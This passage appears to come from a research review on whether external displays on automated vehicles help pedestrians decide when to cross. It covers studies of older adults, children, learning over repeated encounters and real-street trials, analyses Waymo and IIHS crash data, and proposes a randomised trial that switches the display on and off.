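|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 5.6 s | 4.1 s | 4.3 s | 0.03 s | 1.68 s | 1.40 s |
| Young adults | 5.4 s | 3.9 s | 5.0 s | – | 2.51 s | 1.33 s |
| Older adults | 6.4 s | 4.5 s | 5.7 s | −0.78 s | 0.80 s | −0.62 s |

Older people decided 1.8 s sooner with text than without a display, a slightly larger gain than in the other groups. Animation saved them only 0.7 s and barely improved their margin. Some found it distracting and struggled to follow both the moving image and the vehicle. This is close to what critics of displays fear, that the effort of reading them uses up most of the benefit.

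The three button presses probably slowed people down, so the margins don't estimate danger on a real road. The AVs also kept their speed, so anyone who decided sooner had a larger margin. People could get a good score fastest by believing the words "Please proceed" at once, and the experiment had no way to penalise those who didn't check the vehicle.

*Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a display helps older people judge braking. At a laboratory in France, 20 young people (average age 25) and 20 elderly people (average age 67.5) watched an AV stop in eight different ways. They rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100, first without a display and then with one, but did not cross. They also rated the same stops as passengers in a driving simulator.

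Elderly pedestrians rated an emergency stop that ended 5 m away at 67 points, and young pedestrians rated it at 51. As passengers, the elderly participants rated the same stop 36 points lower. They had apparently not seen from the pavement how hard the AV was braking. The display combined symbols on the grille with a projected crosswalk that was amber during braking and green after the stop. With this display, the two age groups' ratings of the 5 m stop no longer differed significantly. For an emergency stop 2 m away, the difference shrank from 15 points to 10.

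Bellet and colleagues conclude that the display helped elderly people judge the braking more accurately. It may have, but the trials with the display always came second, so practice could also explain the result. The conclusion also relies on agreement with younger people, which is not the same as accuracy. Elderly pedestrians' acceptance of AVs rose from 56 to 93 points with the display, but the experiment can't show whether that much confidence would be justified on a street.

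Older pedestrians may not notice a display, in which case it can't help them. In *Age-Based Differences in Pedestrians’ Feeling of Trust and Safety*, Sahaï, Puscasu and Métayer (2024) had 34 people cross in front of a real self-driving car on a closed track, without telling them about the luminous hourglass that appeared when the car gave way. By day, six of the 12 older people missed it, compared with one of the seven young adults. Only three older people took part at night, too few for a comparison. Participants who noticed the signals didn't feel significantly more trust or safety with a signal than without one. The hourglass appeared only when the car had almost stopped, so pedestrians hardly needed it.

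### Children and people using phones

There is less evidence on children than on older adults. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) compared adults with children aged 8 to 12 in front of a driverless car whose roof light changed from red to green when it yielded. Adults crossed sooner if the light changed early. Children responded most to a late change and waited longer than they did without a signal. Without a signal, they tended to cross before a gradually braking car had stopped, which the researchers call a concerning over-reliance on the car's movement.

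A late green light made the children wait for a car that was stopping. This counts as hesitation in the four-outcome analysis, but the delay may be worthwhile for a child who would otherwise step out too soon. Children who follow the light this closely could be in danger if it were wrong. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, cite an experiment by Deb and colleagues in which children relied entirely on displays. The 11- and 12-year-olds in Taiwan decided about as quickly as young adults but walked more slowly, so they would have less time to correct a mistake.

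There is even less evidence on phone users, because none of these experiments compared people using phones in front of vehicles with and without displays. The Loughborough experiment included a phone conversation but no displays, and the memory experiments left people's eyes free, unlike reading a message on a phone. A light band might help someone who looks up late understand what the traffic is doing, or it might draw the one glance they would otherwise have given to the vehicle's movement.

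### Does the effort wear off?

Supporters of displays can argue that any extra mental load is temporary, because an unfamiliar signal takes effort only until people have learned it. To test this, researchers need to measure workload with and without the display at several stages of practice. If W is the workload score after t encounters, the extra load is

extra load(t) = W with display(t) − W without display(t)

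If the claim is true, this difference should start above zero and shrink with practice. A fall in the first term alone is not enough to support the claim, because people may be getting used to the task.

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people aged 19 to 34 in the Leeds CAVE. One group saw a pulsing cyan band on some of the yielding AVs, and the other saw flashing headlights. Participants received no explanation of the signals. There were three blocks of trials, each with 12 signals. The table averages the published times at which participants started crossing, across all speeds and time gaps.

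| Block | Band group, no signal | Band group, signal | Headlights group, no signal | Headlights group, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 s | 2.58 s | 3.29 s | 1.86 s |
| 2 | 2.60 s | 2.34 s | 2.73 s | 1.84 s |
| 3 | 2.34 s | 2.07 s | 2.46 s | 1.51 s |

The headlights, which British pedestrians already understood, saved more than a second from the start. The band saved almost nothing in the first block and about a quarter of a second after that. Lee and colleagues conclude that people needed at least 12 encounters to learn it. However, across the three blocks, the band's effect was statistically significant at only one of the 12 combinations of speed and time gap.

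The unfamiliar band did not appear to slow people down at first, as it might have if they had stopped to puzzle over it. They may have ignored it. By the third block, people in this group started 0.5 s sooner with the band than they had in the first block, but they also started 0.3 s sooner without it. More than half of the improvement with the band therefore seems to have come from general practice.

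An explanation can replace some of this practice. *Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with a strip of light on the windscreen, in which a bright segment moved according to the pedestrian's position. Half of the 30 participants first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the display. When the vehicle yielded, the display led those who had seen the video to press a button to cross 1.35 s sooner, compared with 0.48 s sooner for the others.

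The display made people who had watched the video feel safer from the first trial. For the others, this benefit started near zero and grew, and the published coefficients suggest that they caught up after six or seven encounters. People also pressed the button sooner as the trials went on, but the reported results don't show a greater improvement with the display than without it. The researchers did not report workload and analysed only trials in which the vehicle yielded. They therefore rightly caution that an earlier crossing isn't necessarily a safer one.

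Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio measured workload over repeated encounters in an experiment at Ulm. Three times, the 18 participants had to cross a 6.5 m road while AVs passed at 50 km/h, at most 40 m apart in each lane. Every AV signalled that it would not yield, but participants knew that the AVs had emergency brakes.

| Measure | First run | Third run |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 10.5 | 7.9 |
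| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.67 |
| Time on the pavement | 25.1 s | 17.9 s |

All three changes were statistically significant, but participants' ratings of how well they understood the AVs did not change significantly (p = 0.89). In every run, an AV had to make an emergency stop, and there were four collisions in total. Participants had probably learned that AVs would brake for them whatever the display showed. Five said they would also cross in front of such AVs in real life, while 11 said they would wait.

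Lower workload and faster crossing therefore don't prove that people have learned to read a display. Every AV in this part of the experiment had a display, so the results also can't show whether any extra load wore off. The Leeds learning experiment and the one with the explanatory video don't settle this either, because they measured how soon people crossed and how they felt about it, not how workload changed with practice.

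### Easier reading or less checking

Practised pedestrians may cross sooner because they recognise the display's message faster or because they no longer check the traffic. Both explanations predict the same crossing times but different results on other measures.

| Measure after practice | If reading has become easier | If people check less |
|---|---|---|
| Where people look | Shorter looks at the display, as much attention to vehicles as before | Less attention to the AV's movement and the other lanes |
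| Response to a false "yielding" signal | As many people notice that the AV isn't braking | More people walk out |
| Response to a car in the next lane that doesn't stop | People still let it pass | More people step in front of it |

False signals provide the most direct test, but people become more careful after one bad experience, so each participant can be tested cleanly only once. Researchers would have to show the false signal to one group early on and to another after long practice. For example, if 20% of people walked out at first and 36% did so after practice, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 120 people in each group. That is several times as many as took part in most of these experiments.

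Practice on real streets would also last for months rather than an hour. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* followed 21 people over three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting. As they gained experience, they felt safe crossing when a yielding AV was closer, if it had a display. Either explanation could account for this change. *Over time and under pressure* (2026), a virtual-reality study of how pedestrians adapt to AVs, added eye tracking and body signals, which are better suited to showing whether experienced pedestrians still watch the traffic.

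## Evidence from real streets

On a real street, pedestrians can get hurt, have somewhere to go and may not know that some vehicles carry displays. Field experiments include these conditions but allow researchers less control. In most of them, the vehicle always stops for safety, so they can show whether a display reduces hesitation but not whether it prevents dangerous crossings.

### Seen by most, used by few

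An early field experiment at Duke University tested two displays on 50 people. One showed a "walk" or "don't walk" symbol, and the other showed the vehicle's speed. Neither significantly changed how long people took to decide, compared with no display.

In *Did It See Me?* (Clamann, 2017), 76% of participants said afterwards that they had seen the display, but only 12% (six people) said they had used it to decide. When asked for the main information behind their decision, 56% named the vehicle's distance, 46% its speed and 4% the display. Yet 46% said a display makes the decision easier, so asking people whether they like displays is a poor way to find out whether they use them.

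Pedestrians may also have trouble reading a display in time. Under the guidelines Clamann cites, letters must be 15 cm tall to be readable from 30 m, which makes "Safe to Cross" about 1.2 m wide. The US manual for road signs requires letters 50% taller, which would make the phrase about 1.8 m wide, roughly the width of a car. A moving display would need even larger letters. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 m in 2.2 s, so text that fits on a bumper may become readable only after many pedestrians have decided whether to cross.

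### An earlier start in Munich

*Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew et al., 2022) tested light displays on a road at the Technical University of Munich that other people were also using. To keep the 30 participants from concentrating on the car, the researchers told them the experiment was about GPS tracking. Participants walked a set route and met a BMW whose driver was hidden under a seat cover. The car approached at 20 km/h, began braking 7 m away and stopped 4 m away. The display, if there was one, came on when the car began braking.

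| Display | Average time before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 s |
| Lit segment that follows the pedestrian ("I saw you") | 1.71 s |
| Pulsing band with a lamp aimed at the pedestrian | 1.54 s |
| Pulsing band ("I'm letting you go ahead") | 1.41 s |

Pedestrians crossed significantly earlier with both versions that had the pulsing band than with no display. The segment that followed the pedestrian did not make crossing significantly earlier, perhaps because people can know that a car has seen them without knowing that it will stop. Almost everyone noticed the band, but only 13 people noticed the lamp.

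The band alone saved 0.9 s, somewhat more than the half-second in the Minho headset experiment, so the effect doesn't seem to be an artefact of virtual reality. However, the published speed and distances imply that the car stopped about 1.1 s after it began braking, so even with the band, people on average set off after the car had stopped. The display shortened their hesitation in front of a stationary car and gave them little or no advance notice.

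The result is also less certain than a sample of 30 would suggest. The researchers had to discard the data from one of the two crossing points, and the published test statistics imply that the comparison included only 23 people. The car stopped in all 12 runs, so participants could learn to cross without looking at the display. The displays appeared in random order, so this learning would not favour any of them, but it could have made the differences between them smaller.

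Earlier test-track results from the same European project, interACT, were less favourable. Loew and colleagues report that an experiment in Turin suggested the displays might not affect crossing decisions, although one could make people more comfortable.

### A car that really drove itself

In many field experiments, a hidden person drives the "automated" car. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) instead reports an experiment with a car that drove itself, with a backup driver on board. The 32 participants, aged 40 on average, crossed in front of it at a crosswalk on the University of Alcalá campus in Spain. An LED strip on the bumper was red while the car kept its speed and turned green when it began to brake. Participants had learned beforehand what the colours meant.

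The car approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 40 m or harder from 20 m, with the strip on or off. In a first run, it did not stop, so that participants would believe it might not yield. The confidence averages below come from the published counts of participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how sure they were that the car would yield.

| Braking | Confidence, display off | Confidence, display on | Did people cross earlier with the display? |
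|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 5.3 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Harder | 4.7 | 5.3 | No significant difference |

When the vehicle braked harder, the display made people more confident but didn't lead them to cross sooner. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the risk people perceive in the vehicle's movement influences them more than the display does. If so, people on a real road don't simply obey a green light, which is reassuring.

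The display may instead have had less effect in the harder-braking runs because it gave pedestrians less notice. The light turned green when braking began, about 9.6 s before the car stopped in the gentle runs but only 4.8 s before in the harder ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the timing of the light independently of the braking.

Even the harder braking was mild, with half the deceleration used in the 2019 virtual-reality experiment from Delft and Munich, and the display never gave incorrect information.

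### Braking and stopping position as a message

The newest field results concern movement. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and Technische Universität Berlin tested an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz. So far only preliminary results have been published, in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on the German science news service idw. It does not include participant numbers.

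One experiment simulated a shuttle that was self-driving, remotely controlled or driven by a human. Who or what controlled it made no significant difference to how people experienced the encounter. Higher speed made the encounter feel slightly less safe and comfortable but more efficient. In the other experiment, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both substantially affected people's impressions.

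Neither experiment, as described, compared the shuttle with and without an external display, but if people feel much the same whether or not someone is driving, the driver's absence may leave less for a display to make up for than supporters suppose. A 2018 field experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues offers similar evidence. Its 24 participants believed that some of the cars were driving themselves, but the shortest gap they would accept for crossing didn't differ significantly between those cars and ordinary ones.

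An AV that brakes early and stops well short of a crossing also gives pedestrians a signal they already understand. This signal is harder to get wrong because the vehicle has to slow down to give it. However, the AV may be braking for something other than the pedestrian, such as the queue at the traffic light in Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment.

### What driverless taxis show

Some displays are already in service, but not all are mainly meant to help people cross. Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, described symbols on the roof dome that show a rider getting in or out, to warn other road users that a door might open. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* describes a dome signal indicating that the vehicle has detected the collision.

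Two other signals concern pedestrians. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes moving grey and white rectangles that mean the vehicle is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol that means someone is crossing. This was the plan when Waymo introduced the signals, and the fleet may have changed since.

The rectangles are allocentric and unfamiliar, so pedestrians would probably have to learn what they mean, as they did with the light band in the Leeds learning experiment. The pedestrian symbol is familiar. It means that someone is already in the road, which is useful to drivers who can't see past the taxi, but a person still on the kerb could misread it as an invitation to cross, since many experimental displays use a walking figure for that.

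Neither signal indicates that the taxi will not yield, so, like the displays in the 2019 experiment from Delft and Munich, they may save pedestrians time without making them warier of vehicles that keep going.

### Guidance and lighting rules

US policy has encouraged such communication without prescribing a display. Clamann quotes the federal guidance of the time, which was that manufacturers should consider how to tell pedestrians about an AV's state, for example whether it had identified someone at an intersection and was yielding, but calls it ambiguous. A year later, Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that there was no industry standard for these signals, or even agreement that AVs would need them. Ford was using a blinking screen above the windshield, while the start-up Drive.ai put English text on the sides of its vans in Dallas.

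A display that follows guidance on communication may still break vehicle-lighting rules. The US vehicle-lighting standard, FMVSS 108, has long prohibited extra lamps that make the required ones less effective. A display could comply, but a light band so bright that it makes a turn signal hard to see could break the rule. A design that works well in virtual reality might therefore need to be dimmer or placed elsewhere on a real vehicle.

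### Why crash records can't isolate the display

Waymo's safety record is good, but it does not by itself show that the cars' displays work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four metropolitan areas from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The full report, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also breaks the crashes down by type.

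| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The pedestrian figure is based on one Waymo crash in about 50 million miles, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The result is encouraging, but it is compatible with anything from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase relative to the human rate.

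Waymo reports a larger and more certain reduction, with 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. The two comparisons count different crashes, which matters a great deal because there are so few. Waymo's covers only crashes with injuries, while Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The results differ especially clearly for cyclists, where Waymo reports an 82% reduction and the IIHS figures show none.

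Even a precise figure for pedestrian crashes couldn't show what the display contributed, because Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in what they detect, how soon they brake and how patiently they drive. Any of these could prevent a collision without the pedestrian noticing a signal. The reduction in all crashes also varied from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, so local conditions could easily hide a display's effect.

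Comparing Waymo's record before and after it introduced a signal wouldn't show whether the signal made pedestrians safer either. Waymo drove about 40 million of the 50 million miles in 2024. Human drivers would be expected to hit fewer than one pedestrian over the distance it covered in the three years before that. Waymo also expanded to new cities during the period, so any change could have other causes.

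Researchers cannot compare crash rates between operators with different displays, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had two crashes with pedestrians that met the IIHS standard, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage.

The records also leave out the events that a display is most likely to change. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as involving a pedestrian only if there was contact. This excludes anyone who misread a signal, stepped out and jumped back, or who stepped in front of another car without touching the taxi. The researchers judged 33 of the 39 pedestrian crashes in the data for all operators too minor for a police report.

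Some of the best-known AV crashes had little to do with communication. In 2023, a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and no message on the front of the car could have helped. Researchers could learn about displays from crash reports only if investigators recorded what the display was showing, whether the pedestrian could see it and whether the AV was planning to stop.

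### Switching the display on and off

A better test would switch the yielding signal on and off at random in the same cars, running the same software. Sensing, braking and driving style would be the same on average in both conditions. Door warnings and signals after a collision would stay on throughout because they serve other purposes.

Collisions would be too rare to use as the outcome measure. At one pedestrian crash per 50 million miles, the trial would need about 4.5 billion miles to detect even a halving of the crash rate, more than 100 times the distance Waymo drove without a driver in 2024. Near misses are far more common. If one encounter in 100 produced a near miss, the trial would need about 4,700 encounters in each condition to detect a halving of that rate, and somewhat more if the same pedestrians appeared repeatedly.

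How the operator randomises the signal affects what the trial can show.

| What switches on or off | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The signal for each encounter | Compares the same streets at the same times | Pedestrians never get used to a consistent display |
| Each car for a whole day | Simple to run | Pedestrians still meet a mixed fleet |
| All cars in a district for several weeks | Shows the effects of habit and of a consistent fleet | Needs many districts or repeated switches |

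The last option is slower but more useful to regulators because it would show whether people stop checking an AV's movement after weeks of reliable signals, and whether they then take more risks in front of ordinary cars. Switching the signal for each encounter would show its immediate effect sooner.

Researchers would have to define an encounter by something that happens before the signal comes on, such as a pedestrian reaching the kerb while the AV is still 50 m away. The count would then include people who stay on the kerb because of the signal. Researchers should also log the AV's planned action at that moment. An AV that was planning to drive on but stopped for someone who walked out should be counted as non-yielding.

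This also means PET alone isn't enough to identify near misses. A good AV may brake so hard that the pedestrian clears its path with plenty of time, which would make a dangerous crossing look safe. Emergency braking and pedestrians running or jumping back should therefore count as near misses, as should a PET below the chosen threshold. Researchers could use the AV's sensors to apply the same test to vehicles in the next lane, where the "Walk" message misled many people in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

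Analysts could review the footage without knowing whether the signal was on, since an AV's outward-facing cameras don't normally film its own roof. A third condition with a steady light and no message, like the one Lau and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of the message from the effect of making the AV easier to notice.

The main results would be the number of near misses per encounter and, for AVs that yield, how long people waited. A useful display would reduce near misses without increasing waiting times. If near misses rose only after several weeks, that would suggest over-reliance, and footage of where people turned their heads could help confirm it. The fleet couldn't measure mental workload directly, but interviewers at some crossings could ask people how hard the decision had been.

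The operator would have to agree to publish the result whatever it was, and independent researchers would need access to the logs. Nobody yet knows whether people are safer with the signal on, so switching it off is not clearly unethical.

Without switching anything off, an operator should be able to use its logs to work out how often an AV signalled that it was yielding and then drove past a pedestrian who was waiting to cross. That would supply the missing rate of false signals for the break-even calculation.
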